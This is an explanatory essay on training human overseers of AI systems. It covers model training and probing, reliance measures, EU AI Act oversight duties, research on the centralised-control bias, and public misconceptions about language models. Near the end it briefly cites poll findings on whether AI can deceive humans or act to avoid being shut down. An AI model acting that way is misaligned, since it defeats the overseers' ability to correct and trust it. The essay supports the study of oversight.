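# Training human overseers of AI by having them build, fine-tune and probe small models

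## What an overseer needs to know about an AI system

A human overseer's job is to watch an AI system at work, notice when it fails and step in. Examples include a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a scan and an examiner who reviews an AI grader's marks. In explanation-only training, future overseers read, hear or watch an account of how the system works but never change or test a model. In hands-on construction, they build, train, adjust or take apart a small model, on the theory that this will give them a better feel for how large models go wrong. Whether that theory holds depends first on what an overseer needs to know.

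### The job

Suppose a city housing office uses an AI agent to process applications for rent support. An agent is a language model that can take many actions in sequence, such as opening files and searching records, without a person directing each one. For each application, the agent reads the documents, looks up the applicant's income and drafts a decision with reasons. A reviewer then approves the draft, corrects it or sends it back.

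The reviewer has to predict which kinds of application the agent is likely to get wrong, because there is no time to redo them all, and then detect the bad drafts. They also have to diagnose the cause, because a fault learned in training will spoil hundreds of files, while a smudged scan spoils only one. Finally, they have to intervene, which may mean fixing one draft or taking a whole category of applications away from the agent.

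*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same work as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and return to monitoring. Prediction is part of monitoring in this loop rather than a separate step. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer collects signs of trouble scattered among many harmless details until there are enough to justify acting. For this to work, the signs must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Better logs and screens can make the signs available, but noticing and interpreting them depend a good deal on what the overseer already expects to find.

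Workshops on AI grading suggest what happens when overseers lack such expectations. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 student answers marked by an AI and 20 minutes to check them, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using what they understood of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for undeserved points, and one of their main requests was for more insight into its capabilities. There were only four workshops, and they recorded how people experienced the task, not how many errors each approach would catch.

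An effective overseer needs more than knowledge. Faas and colleagues adopt a list of four requirements from Sterz and colleagues: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks, control over one's own conduct (not being exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. Training mostly supplies the knowledge. A well-trained reviewer will still let errors through if they have no authority to reject a draft or only 15 seconds to read it.

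### Where a model's behaviour comes from

The core of the housing agent is a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations. Text goes in as numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

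Training finds them. It starts from random weights, runs an example through the network and measures how far the output falls from the right answer. That measure is the loss. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and every weight moves a little that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

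A very simple network might have one weight, currently 2, and multiply its input by that weight, so an input of 3 gives 6. If the right answer is 9 and the loss is squared error, the loss is 9 and its slope with respect to the weight is −18, so raising the weight slightly will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves to 2.18, the output rises to 6.54 and the loss drops to about 6.05. Training repeats this step with different examples, adjusting billions of weights at once. For a language model, the right answer is the next piece of some real text, and the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

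This procedure never produces a written rule such as "refuse if income is above the limit". The office may put that rule into the agent's instructions, or into ordinary software around the model. But where the model itself behaves as though it followed a rule, a great many weights jointly produce that behaviour, and it may fail on files unlike those in the training data. No single weight or layer controls the behaviour, though people tend to look for one (the centralised-control bias).

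Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the weights that earlier training produced, using a smaller, chosen set of examples. The office's supplier might take a general language model and fine-tune it on a few thousand of the office's past decisions. If past caseworkers tended to refuse applications that came without a rental contract, the updates will push the model towards refusing them too, even if nobody intends it. A reviewer who understands this has a reason to read the files that lack a contract first.

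Probing does not change the model's weights. The investigator runs many inputs through the model, records the activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network), and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to read some property off them, such as whether the applicant is self-employed. If the probe works on new files, the activations carry that information, though the model may still make no use of it when it drafts a decision. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) built an image classifier in much the same way, though they wanted a working classifier more than a test of what the network's numbers contain. They removed the last ten layers of a trained network, kept the rest fixed, and trained a simpler classifier on the 4,096 numbers the network produced for each picture. This classifier distinguished baseball pictures from others, mostly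 of other sports, with over 90% accuracy.

### When a mental model is good enough

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain its behaviour. A mental model of a neural network can't be complete. Glasgow and colleagues point out that even the designers of a trained network can only infer how it will respond to an image it has never processed.

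The useful standard for an overseer's mental model is narrower, namely whether it predicts failures on new inputs. The inputs have to be new because a reviewer may predict familiar failures from memory alone. A mental model can meet this standard even if it is wrong about the mechanism. For example, a reviewer may wrongly believe that the agent "gets flustered" by applicants with two jobs, yet that belief may still be an excellent guide to which files to open. The wrong mechanism becomes a problem when the supplier fine-tunes the AI model again or the office buys a different one. The reviewer then has to work out which of the old expectations still apply, and a mental model with the wrong mechanism gives little help. Using what one learned on one system to judge another is called transfer.

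How accurate the predictions must be depends on how often the system is right. If the agent gets 95% of files right, a reviewer who always predicts success will be right 95% of the time but will never find an error. Glasgow and colleagues built this problem into an experiment in which 149 people predicted how the baseball classifier would label 60 pictures, in three blocks of 20, and were told the result each time. The pictures were hard, and the classifier got 14 of every 20 right, so someone who always predicted that it would be right would score 14 per block. People who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0, then 13.4, then 12.8. From the second block on, a second group also saw the four pictures closest to the target on a map of the network's features. They averaged 12.3, 13.9 and 14.3.

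The extra information helped, and the gap between the groups in the last block is far too large to be due to chance. But after 60 rounds with feedback, one group still scored below what a person would score knowing only that the classifier is usually right, and the other scored barely above it. Overall accuracy may be a little unfair to them, since someone who always predicts that the classifier is right catches no failures, while someone who scores 12 may have caught several but also raised false alarms. A good test of failure prediction would count caught failures and false alarms separately. The second group also became worse at saying whether the pictures showed baseball, falling from 98.9% correct to about 93% once the neighbouring pictures appeared. This is worrying because much of the reason for having an overseer is their independent view of the case.

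### Explaining, predicting and relying

Experiments on people's understanding of AI measure different things, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Some researchers ask people to explain how a system works. Others, as in the baseball study, ask them to predict what it will do. Many only give people decisions to make, offer the AI's advice, and record when people take it, without asking anything about the system.

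A reviewer can have one of these abilities without the others. One might explain weights and loss correctly but have no idea which applications the agent will get wrong. Another might know nothing about neural networks but catch most of the bad drafts, because they know the housing rules well enough to spot a wrong figure. A third might predict the failures well but still approve them when tired at the end of the week. Evidence that people who build models explain them better would therefore not show that they oversee them better.

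Appropriate reliance, the standard for taking an AI's advice, means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting right output is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measure this behaviour and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. A person can trust a system and still check it, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. The review found no agreed set of measures. It classes the participants in 20 of the 22 studies as novices, so the results may not apply to professional reviewers.

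Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that other experiments have since taken up. The person first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. As *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions, relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks only at cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) only at cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

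RAIR = cases where the person switches to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases where the person keeps the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Say the reviewer goes through 40 applications this way. On 25 of them, the reviewer and the agent are both right from the start. On 10, the reviewer is wrong and the agent is right, and the reviewer switches to the agent's answer on 4, so RAIR is 4/10, or 0.4. On the last 5, the reviewer is right and the agent is wrong, and the reviewer keeps their own answer on 3, so RSR is 3/5, or 0.6. The reviewer makes 32 correct decisions in total. Other ways of reviewing the same 40 applications compare as follows.

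| Reviewer | RAIR | RSR | Correct decisions out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one just described | 0.4 | 0.6 | 32 |
| Approves every draft | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| Never changes their mind | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Always picks the right side | 1 | 1 | 40 |

The reviewer who approves everything has higher final accuracy than the one who thinks before deciding, because this agent is better at the task than the reviewer. But the reviewer who approves everything also misses all five of the agent's errors. Final accuracy alone would reward approving without checking, so RSR deserves more attention when assessing oversight.

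These measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that listed features, but a lower RSR than no explanation, though each effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

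RAIR and RSR miss cases where the reviewer and the agent make the same mistake, and those errors are the most likely to reach the applicant. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, count only cases of initial disagreement, which is reasonable because agreement doesn't clearly show whether anyone relied on the system. The housing reviewer, unlike the participants in most of these experiments, also sees the agent's draft before forming a view.

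### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, has three provisions relevant to what overseers must know, but only the weakest applies so far.

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Since 2 February 2025, it has applied to both the providers that supply AI systems and the deployers that use them. Until the amendment, they had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page confirms that the Act prescribes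 no standard training or certificate, and recommends that organisations keep records of the measures they take.

Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on output automatically), interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the Commission's *Article 26* page and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's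 *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits like the housing office's, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers.

None of these articles specifies how to test or teach an overseer's understanding. Gaube and colleagues go a little further, arguing that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific technical skills, including an understanding of model behaviour and error modes, and that organisations have to keep investing in training because reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed to check it. They don't specify a training method either. The housing office could therefore give its reviewers a morning of slides on training data and automation bias, or have them spend a week training a small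 model, fine-tuning it on skewed decisions and probing what changed. The week costs much more, which raises the question of whether reviewers who had built a model would be any better at predicting which applications the agent will get wrong.

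## Why people look for a controller where there is none

When people see an orderly pattern, they tend to assume that something is in charge of it. Mitchel Resnick, a learning researcher at MIT, called this the "centralized mindset" and thought people could get past it by building emergent systems, in which the overall pattern arises from many parts interacting locally and none is in charge. He worked with simulated traffic, ants and termites. A neural network has no part in charge either, so people may well make the same mistake about AI. The case for having overseers build models rests partly on this older research.

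### A jam with nothing in the road

Resnick's *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (1996) describes how about a dozen high-school students used StarLogo, a programming language he had developed. The user writes rules for thousands of simple creatures, which all act at once, and watches what they do together. Most students came for eight to ten sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

Two of them, whom Resnick calls Ari and Fadhil, were learning to drive, so they built a one-lane highway. Each car slowed down if another car was close ahead or if it detected a police radar trap, and otherwise sped up to the limit. A jam formed behind the trap, as they expected. Resnick then asked what would happen if only some cars had radar detectors. Ari thought only those cars would slow down, but Fadhil saw that they would hold up the rest. With detectors in a quarter of the cars, the traffic looked exactly as it had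 before.

Next they took the trap away, which left two rules per car and no obstacle. Fadhil predicted that the cars would end up evenly spaced and moving at a constant speed. The other students Resnick showed the program to also expected smooth traffic, but a jam formed. One student, Frank, explained his surprise by saying, "I didn't think there would be any problem, since there was nothing there."

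Fadhil first suspected that different starting speeds caused the jams, but jams still formed when the pair gave every car the same speed. They formed because the program placed the cars at random positions. A car that starts two spaces behind another has to brake, while a car four spaces behind may not. The braking car forces the one behind it to brake, and so on down the line. When the students spaced the cars evenly, every car accelerated smoothly to the speed limit and no jam formed. Their first prediction was therefore right for perfectly regular traffic, which drivers never meet.

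The jam also moved backwards, which surprised the students again because every car in it was moving forwards. Cars leave the front of a jam as they reach open road, while new cars arrive at the back and slow down, so the jam drifts back along the road.

### By lead or by seed

Frank and another student, Ramesh, had noticed that the ants in their ant farms gathered their dead into neat piles, and they tried to reproduce this. Ramesh first proposed that each ant keep its own cemetery. Frank preferred to mark one patch of ground with a chemical and have all the ants bring their dead there. Resnick asked who would choose the patch. "Maybe God?" said Frank, laughing, and then suggested that the leader of the ants could tell them. Ramesh rejected having no fixed site because he thought the ants would then have no reason to gather the dead. Both were also sure that no ant should be allowed to take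 a body from an existing pile. They eventually wrote a version with no leader and no fixed site, but only after a lot of resistance.

A student called Callie, working with Resnick, had solved nearly the same problem with termites and wood chips. A termite without a chip picked up the first one it bumped into, and a termite carrying a chip put it down when it bumped into another. She and Resnick doubted that this would work, since termites would keep taking chips from the piles. They ran it with 1,000 termites and 2,000 scattered chips. After 2,000 steps there were about 100 piles, averaging 15 chips each, and after 20,000 steps there were 34 piles, averaging 44. A pile can grow or shrink, but once it has disappeared, nothing can restart it, because termites only drop chips next to other chips. So the number of piles can only fall, and the surviving piles get bigger on average.

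Resnick concluded that people explain patterns "by lead or by seed". They assume either that a leader organises the pattern or that it grew from an existing irregularity, such as a broken bridge or a marked patch of ground. The second assumption is reasonable, because the uneven gaps between the cars were also a kind of seed. But those gaps came from the traffic itself, and the students were looking for a cause outside it.

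### How far the evidence goes

Resnick argues that experts share the bias, and his main example is the slime mould. When food runs short, its separate cells gather into clusters. For years biologists believed that special "pacemaker" cells signalled the others to gather. In 1970, Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel published a model in which identical cells gather without any pacemaker, but for about another decade other researchers still assumed that one was necessary.

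In his other example, two visiting computer scientists who already knew that jams move backwards watched the traffic program. One suggested that Los Angeles freeways have so many accidents because the jams go one way while the cars rush the other. His colleague objected, "Cars crash into other cars, not into traffic jams," and it took them half an hour to sort this out. How fast two cars close on each other depends on their own speeds, and no car in the jam is coming towards the driver behind.

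The habit of looking for a controller is strong partly because it is often correct. A farmer did plant the neat rows of corn, for example. Families and schools also have people in charge, and children who used an earlier programming language of Resnick's, in which several program parts sent each other messages, always put one part in charge of the rest. One child called it "the teacher", and another called it "the mother". Resnick gives most weight to a third reason, that each of us feels like a single self making the decisions and so expects other systems to have one too.

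As the students went on, most of them started to use other ideas. Resnick collected five of these as loose guides:

- Positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change, can build things as well as wreck them. One technology firm attracts suppliers, which attract more firms.
- Randomness can help create order, as the uneven gaps between cars did when they started a jam.
- A group may behave quite differently from its members. In his phrase, a flock isn't a big bird.
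- A jam or a pile can stay the same thing while everything in it is replaced.
- The surroundings do some of the work. One student designed a second chemical for his ants to cancel an old food trail, when he could have let the trail evaporate.

This is weak evidence about people in general. The students were willing to come to MIT for an experimental project. Resnick suggested projects, challenged their assumptions and helped with the programming, and he also judged how their thinking changed. He reports no comparison group or test scores, and he calls the work a first step. It shows convincingly that some people assume there is a leader, but it doesn't show how common this is or whether StarLogo stopped anyone from doing so.

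The failed predictions are also weaker evidence of the bias than they seem, because almost anyone will struggle to work out in their head what a long line of cars will do, whether or not they believe in leaders. Frank's leader ant is stronger evidence, because nothing in the problem required a leader.

### Confusing the parts with the whole

Wilensky and Resnick (1999), in *Thinking in Levels*, traced many such errors to a confusion of levels, in which people expect the whole to behave like its parts or credit the parts with the aims of the whole. They thought the word "level" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. On an organisation chart, people at a higher level give orders to those below. Months and years are levels in another sense, since twelve months add up to a year. A traffic jam arises from how its cars react to one another, so it neither controls them nor is just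 their sum.

Wilensky and Resnick tested this with a simulation of slime mould. Each cell drops a chemical, senses it in three directions and turns towards the strongest concentration, while the chemical spreads and evaporates. With enough cells, clusters form. They asked about two dozen people, from high-school students to MIT researchers, what would happen if each cell could sense in five directions instead of three. More than three-quarters got it wrong. Most expected fewer, larger clusters, but the clusters were smaller and more numerous.

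If people had guessed between the two answers, about half would have been wrong, so something was pulling them towards the wrong one. Many reasoned that the cells were trying to get together and that a better sense of smell would help. But the cells only follow the scent, with no aim of forming a group. When they follow it better, they meet neighbours sooner and stay closer to them, so a few cells are enough to hold a cluster together. This task is closer to an overseer's work than the ant cemetery is, because people had to predict how a change in the parts would alter the whole. The housing office's reviewers face a similar question whenever the supplier improves one component of the agent.

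Effects can also be out of proportion to their causes. Benjamin, another StarLogo student, released 300 simulated turtles into a world with a limited food supply, and about 150 survived. When he started with 1,000, only 28 survived. "We started with more, why should we end up with less?" he asked. The food shortage was much worse with 1,000 turtles.

Benjamin's question reflects what the learning scientist Michael Jacobson called a "clockwork" view. *Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders' Experiences to Reveal Understanding* (Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska, 2014) summarises Jacobson's 2001 finding that students tend to assume central control, single causes, predictable actions and effects proportional to their causes. They also focus on fixed structures and separate events. Experts are more likely to use a "complex systems" view, in which order needs no controller, chance plays a part, small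 actions can have large effects, and the system keeps adjusting.

Someone can presumably hold some of these beliefs without the others. A reviewer may accept that no single weight controls the housing agent and still assume that a trivial change in an application can affect the decision only trivially. That assumption could do more harm than believing in a controller, because it gives the reviewer a reason not to check.

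### Chi's missing category

Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, argues that the bias is more than a bad habit, because learners have no category for emergent processes. A few surprising simulations may therefore not be enough to correct it. Learners do have a category for direct processes, where particular parts produce the pattern. In blood circulation, for example, the heart pumps, the valves stop the blood from flowing back, and if one part fails, we can say what will go wrong.

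Diffusion can look directed even though no molecule is heading anywhere. When a beaker of blue water is connected to a beaker of clear water, the blue seems to flow across until both are the same shade. Suppose there are 100 dye molecules on the left and none on the right, and each has a 10% chance of crossing in a given minute. On average, 10 cross in the first minute. In the second, 9 of the remaining 90 go right and 1 of the 10 comes back, which leaves 82 on the left and 18 on the right. Eventually there are about 50 on each side and about 5 cross each way every minute, so the colour stops changing even though the molecules move as much as before.

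Students usually describe diffusion as if it were a direct process. One eighth-grader, explaining how carbon dioxide leaves the blood in the lungs, said that "it wants to get out into a lower concentration". The student described the oxygen coming in first and then all the carbon dioxide going out, each gas with its own destination. Chi lists ten attributes that distinguish direct processes from emergent ones, and this explanation has several of the direct attributes: the steps happen in sequence, the two gases play different roles, and the movement has a purpose.

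As evidence that the category matters, she compares how well students learn the two topics. Of 24 eighth-graders who read a textbook passage on circulation, 12 at first mistakenly believed that blood travels in a single loop from the heart to the body and back. Afterwards only one still thought so, and 71% of all 24 understood the correct double loop, which also passes through the lungs. Studies of diffusion that used versions of the same textbook found that only about 3 of 100 tenth-graders and 1 of 252 eighth-graders understood it well.

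The gap is enormous, but the studies are only roughly comparable. The circulation students worked in a laboratory, where some were told to explain each sentence to themselves, while the larger diffusion study took place in ordinary classrooms. The researchers also used different standards for what counted as understanding. Chi acknowledges that she had not yet systematically tested whether students' explanations fit her two categories.

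The theory has changed a good deal since then, and its current form, PAIR-C, appears in *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* (2023). The letters stand for the pattern, the agents, their interactions, the relations among those interactions, and the causal mechanism that links agents to pattern. Direct processes are now called "sequential". The paper's main example compares wolves chasing prey with ants foraging, since both can form a line.

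| | Sequential: wolves hunting | Emergent: ants foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The line grows as more wolves join it | The line forms gradually out of the whole scattered group |
| Agents | One wolf or a few are responsible | All the ants together are responsible |
| Interactions | Some wolves have special roles, such as killing the prey | Any ant can do the same things with any other ant |
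| Relations | Steps come in order and depend on earlier steps | Interactions happen at the same time and independently |
| Causal mechanism | Each new step adds to the pattern so far | At each moment, the pattern is the sum of everything the ants are doing |

According to PAIR-C, students explain ants as if they were wolves because they know only the first column. Interviewers often notice that students readily give up a wrong explanation when challenged, then confidently offer another wrong one. PAIR-C would account for this, since the students would be taking a different item from the same column.

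The first of two problems with this is how the columns came about. The left column comes from students' wrong answers about emergent processes, and the right from looking for the opposite of each and checking it against the scientific explanation. Those wrong answers therefore can't also count as independent evidence for the theory. The right column does overlap with a list of properties that Jacobson and colleagues drew from complex systems themselves, which is some support.

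The other problem is in the last row, where PAIR-C treats the sum at one moment as unrelated to the sum at the next. That seems wrong for Resnick's cases, and even for the ants in the table, because the scent an ant leaves now attracts other ants later. Positive feedback, the first of Resnick's guides, depends on this kind of link.

### Learners may already have the pieces

Not everyone accepts that anything is missing. The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued in the 1980s that people's intuitive physics is a large collection of fragments drawn from ordinary experience, rather than a coherent theory. One fragment is the idea that things need constant effort to keep moving, which is true of a heavy box on a carpet but not of a puck on ice. On this view, called "knowledge in pieces", a teacher's job is to help learners use each fragment where it applies. Resnick wanted later research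 to find the fragments behind the centralised mindset.

Chi replies that wrong answers look fragmentary because students draw on different attributes of the same category. Ten attributes can combine in 1,023 ways, so one mistaken category could produce many different errors. That is possible, but then almost any wrong answer would fit the theory.

Grotzer and colleagues looked for the useful fragments by interviewing eight pupils from the fourth and sixth grades. They asked about familiar things, such as why a cafeteria gets louder and how a video goes viral, and about similar cases in nature, such as how birds space out their nests. Before any teaching, 114 of the 156 statements they counted, or 73%, gave decentralised explanations, so the children were already using something like the concept they supposedly lacked. After four to six lessons the figure was 78%, which was not a significant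 change.

How closely the children's explanations match Chi's category is open to dispute. Grotzer and colleagues counted a statement as decentralised if it had many separate agents contributing to the result, so "they all picked their own place" was enough. Chi's definition is stricter. Far fewer of the children's explanations described interactions that feed on one another, though one boy gave such an explanation before the lessons began. He said that when people start talking, those nearby have to talk louder to hear each other, and then the next group does the same, until everyone is very loud. If a child can explain this untaught, the category can't be wholly missing in everyone, but we can't tell from eight pupils how many people have it.

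The children also had an easier task than Resnick's students. They already knew that cafeterias get loud and only had to explain why, whereas Ari and Fadhil had to predict what their cars would do. Grotzer and colleagues point out this difference, and it probably explains much of the disagreement. The harder task matters more for overseers because they have to predict failures.

The two sides also disagree about partial answers. Sharona Levy and Uri Wilensky asked ten sixth-graders how a class spreads out across a gym, and found that the children often reasoned about small clusters or rows, a level between the individual and the whole class. Levy and Wilensky saw this as a stepping stone. Under PAIR-C, it is the same mistake as naming a leader, because it still attributes what everyone does to a subgroup.

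### What this means for training

If Chi is right, a week of building small models could leave the centralised-control bias untouched. Trainees would watch a model learn and then look for the weight responsible, because they would have no other way to interpret it. Trainers should first tell them that their usual kind of explanation doesn't fit, then teach the emergent category in general terms, using contrasts like the wolves and the ants, and only then discuss a particular model. Because the category is general, it should also help trainees understand the next system the office buys. In reply to the objection that people switch between categories quite easily, the PAIR-C paper says that they can once they have both. A child who calls a whale a fish accepts the correction because the child already knows what a mammal is.

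In a 2012 experiment by Chi and colleagues, pupils who studied emergence in general before studying diffusion gained more than pupils who had a filler lesson first. But both groups gained, and Grotzer and colleagues note that the experiment shows teaching emergence as a category can help, but does not rule out that learners could have built the category from what they knew.

If learners already have the pieces, training should start from something they know from experience. Housing reviewers may know how a backlog grows when each caseworker puts off the hard files, though nobody decides to have a backlog. They could write that down as rules for each caseworker, predict what will happen, run the simulation and work out why their prediction was wrong, then do the same with a small neural network. A trainer using this approach would be pleased if a reviewer explained the backlog in terms of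 small groups of caseworkers, while a trainer following PAIR-C would correct that explanation.

The second approach has an advantage for AI in particular, because neural networks don't fit neatly into either of Chi's categories. Under PAIR-C's quick test, a process is sequential if its interactions come in a fixed order and depend on one another. A network's layers meet both conditions, so a reviewer who applied the test would group the network with the wolves and look for the part responsible, which is the mistake the training is meant to prevent. Training a network also differs from what ants do, because it adjusts every weight to lower one overall loss. Anyone who wants to teach overseers the missing category directly will first have to rework it to fit networks.

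Overseers should not learn that there is never a controller, either. Resnick warned against treating centralised and decentralised explanations as a simple either/or choice, and both apply to the housing agent. If it wrongly refuses every applicant who has a lodger, the cause may be spread over millions of weights, or it may be one badly worded sentence in the office's instructions. The reviewer should read the instructions first, because that takes five minutes.

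## What people get wrong about learned AI systems

Resnick's students knew they were looking at ants and cars, but people who use AI often have the wrong idea of what kind of thing it is. They may take it for a store of answers, a set of rules written by a programmer, or a mind. They also tend to assume that a system that can do something hard can do anything easier. Not all of these beliefs involve looking for a controller, but any of them could lead a housing reviewer to check the wrong files.

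### A database or a rulebook

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds to a question, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human writes the answer. Only 28% said it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, which Mishra counts as the correct answer. Among regular users the figure was 27%, so using chatbots doesn't seem to correct these misconceptions.

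*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found the same idea among students. Fifty-two of them explained why language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. One student thought that models search their dataset for the closest piece of data and answer from that. Someone who believes this might expect a model to leave out a fact it doesn't have, when it may well make up something plausible instead. Only 51% of people in the American poll knew that AI can make things up.

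The database idea is sometimes partly right, though. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that one assistant may be able to read an organisation's internal records but not the internet, while another can read the files on the user's computer. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) asked children how a chatbot made for them worked, and counted "search on the internet" as a partly correct answer. The housing agent does look up each applicant's income, and then it writes the reasons for its decision. Its reviewer needs to know which parts of a draft came from a record and which the model generated, and a poll question with one right answer can't test whether the reviewer can tell them apart.

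Many people also think that AI follows rules written by programmers. When the pollsters asked how AI learns to write, 33% said that programmers wrote rules for it and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39% knew that it had learned from huge amounts of text. Older people were the most likely to choose the answer about programmers, which is a reasonable guess for anyone who knows a little about ordinary software. Computing teachers try to give students a picture of what the machine does as it runs each piece of code, but *Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Computing Education* (2021) argues that neural networks need a very different picture, and finds little research on what it should be.

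Some lessons may even encourage the mistake. *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (Carrisi, Marras and Vergallo, 2025) describes a course for 31 fifth-graders. The first module teaches that computers follow precisely defined human instructions and that errors in AI come from flaws in human design. In the same module, the pupils train a simple image recogniser and can see that it makes mistakes later if they label an apple as a fish. A person caused those mistakes by mislabelling the apple, without writing any rule about apples. A housing reviewer who misses this difference may expect the agent to treat like cases alike, and the supplier to fix a fault by finding and deleting the bad line of code.

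### A mind behind the words

Others think of AI as more like a person. Of the children who tried a storytelling toy in *Tinker Tales* (2026), 30% thought AI "listens like a person", 20% thought it changes words into numbers, and half thought it creates stories by itself.

Adults' beliefs about this depend partly on what they have just heard. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans without AI expertise to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. All participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. The companion video raised the ratings, but the machine video, which explained how the models generate text, didn't lower them.

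In a second experiment, with 604 people, the machine video made viewers less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. A few minutes of explanation therefore seems to have made people more careful without changing which mental capacities they thought the system had. This counts somewhat against the theory that trainers must correct a person's picture of AI before that person can oversee it well.

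Thinking of a model as a mind can mislead people most when the model appears to explain itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reads like someone thinking aloud. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether 80 people could tell which steps in such texts depended on which others. They got 29% of the multiple-choice questions right on average, and nobody did much better. A reviewer could follow every step of the agent's reasons for a refusal and still be wrong about what produced it. People also expect AI to choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose were closer to human choices than to the model's.

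But people can also see too little agency in AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a poll of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Fewer than half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans, and even fewer correctly judged whether it can act to avoid being shut down. A reviewer who thinks of the agent as a mere tool has no reason to check for either behavior.

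*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), a taxonomy rather than a survey, treats "thinks like a human" and "understands nothing" as two forms of the same mistake. It also lists the claim that language models are "just autocomplete", which takes the poll's correct answer too far. A model is first trained to predict the next word, but we can infer little from that about what it can do once it has tools and a task.

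### Good at hard things, so good at easy ones

An overseer sees some of a system's answers and has to guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make that guess. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They changed it more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

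Some of the revisions were badly mistaken. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse in use because people overestimate what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People who try out the first model will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. People who try out the second may conclude that it can do any mathematics. If they then give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third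 of them wrong.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model to imitate the participants' judgements and scored its confidence against the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4 came out best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, a weighting that suits a user who wants to be 99% sure.

In the second result, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best of the eight, a much weaker model called Alpaca 7B, scored 0.392. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is roughly the simulated people's average doubt about questions that the model gets wrong, so they were about 60% confident in wrong answers from either model. This misplaced confidence is a more useful finding than the ranking, which depends on tiny differences between models that are now long out of date.

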